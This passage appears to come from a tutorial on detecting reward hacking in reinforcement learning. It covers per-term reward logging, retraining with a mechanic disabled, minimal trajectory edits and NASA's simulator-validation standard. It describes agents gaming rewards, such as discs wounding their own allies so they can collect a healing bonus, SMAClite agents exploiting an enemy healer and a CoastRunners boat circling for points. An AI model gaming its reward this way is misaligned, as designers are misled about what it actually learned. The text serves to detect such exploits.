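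A return above the ceiling can also mean that the designer overlooked a legitimate strategy, so it is a reason to examine the fights. SMAClite's agents exceeded their supposed maximum by repeatedly exploiting an enemy healer for extra reward.

During training, the designer logs each term of the reward separately, since a rising total can hide a fall in one term. In the disc fight, the total might rise from 1.5 to 2.0 while the win bonus falls from 1 to 0, because the healing reward has risen from 0.5 to 2.0. Logging shots at allies and the length of fights would help explain these changes. These logs are less useful for finding a bug that helps the agent do what the designer wants to reward, such as one that lets it pass through a wall to reach cover.

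### Training again with the mechanic switched off

After training, the designer makes the heal action restore nothing and trains a new policy from scratch with the same reward. The action stays available and still uses up a step, so only its effect changes. If the healing bonus rises as much as before, it wasn't measuring healing.

The closeness reward fails this test. A disc can wound an ally with its first shot and then stand beside that ally for 200 steps, so the bonus can reach 4.0 whether or not healing works. The reward for restored health passes because it is always zero when healing doesn't work. The designer should look at the bonus alone, because a team can still learn to win without healing.

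Passing this test shows only that the bonus depends on the mechanic. The ally-shooter also earns the bonus only when healing works, so the test can't detect it. To detect it, the designer can leave healing on, make shots pass through allies, and train again. If the healing bonus falls from 2.0 to 0.5, most of the original bonus came from wounds the team inflicted on itself.

Retraining matters because switching off the heal for an already trained policy shows only whether that policy relies on healing, not whether another policy could earn the same reward without it. *ImpossibleBench* applied a similar idea to coding, using tasks with no honest solution.

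A fall in reward is weaker evidence than a rise. Booth and colleagues warn that when researchers remove part of a learning algorithm, performance may drop merely because they tuned the reward with that part in place. Learning also varies from run to run, so the designer should train both versions several times. If full training runs take too much computing time, shorter ones can still expose a fake that is quick to learn, though they may miss one that takes longer.

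### Watching recordings and testing in the target setting

The designer should watch some fights chosen at random, to see what the policy usually does, and some with unusually high rewards, which are more likely to contain an exploit.

When a recorded trajectory contains suspicious behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. In a recording of the ally-shooter, removing the shots at the ally also removes the wounds the disc could heal, so the edited version scores 2.0 lower even though the disc behaves better. The edited version must still be possible in the simulator, so a designer can't delete a shot and keep the heal that depended on it.

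The last test is to run the policy where it will be used. For the discs, this might be the finished game with human opponents. It is best to compare several policies, because this also shows whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Kadian and colleagues found that their simulator did this much better once simulated robots stopped sliding along walls. If a policy does badly in this test, the earlier tests help to locate the fault. If the reward passed them, the simulator may still have the wrong physics or opponents.

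### How NASA judges a simulator fit for use

Engineers have formal procedures for deciding whether a simulator is good enough for a stated purpose. One is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which contains 43 requirements. NASA's companion handbook (2026) traces this work to the investigators of the 2003 Columbia space shuttle accident, who called for better development and documentation of simulations.

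The developers first record the simulator's intended use, what they simplified or left out, how these choices affect that use, and the range of inputs for which the simulator works. They then verify that the program matches its design and validate it by comparing its results with those of the real system or an acceptable substitute. From these records and tests, they list the permissible uses.

Anyone who later wants to use the simulator writes down the proposed use and compares it with that list. NASA grades the match from 0 to 4. For level 1, what the simulator leaves out must be acceptable for the proposed use. For level 4, the use must fall within the validated range and be nearly identical to earlier uses. Anyone who goes beyond the permissible uses must attach a warning to the results that states which limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences.

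For the original disc simulator, the record might list training discs to concentrate their fire and to retreat as permissible uses, and would list healing, walls and blocked sight as exclusions. A proposal to train healing there would not reach level 1, and the designer would learn this without writing a reward.

NASA sets no minimum level, so each project has to decide what level is sufficient. The procedure also doesn't test rewards, which can fail even when the simulator is perfect. An agent trained in the game CoastRunners faced no simulation error because the game itself was the environment, but rewarding it for its score still taught it to drive a boat in circles in a lagoon.

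Reinforcement learning makes it harder to stay within the permissible uses. An engineer simulating a rocket can keep the inputs inside the validated range, but a policy in training chooses its own actions and may reach states that nobody validated, as the agent in the learned Doom game did when it made fireballs vanish. The designer therefore has to repeat NASA's comparison after training, using the states that the policy visited.

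Gilbert and colleagues propose "Reward Reports", which could cover some of what NASA leaves out. These reports record why the designers chose particular states, actions and rewards, which performance measures they considered, and when to revise the report after evaluating the system in use. For the disc fight, a report could include a note that the healing bonus failed when discs could shoot their allies, and require anyone who changes the damage or healing rules to rerun the scripted policies.
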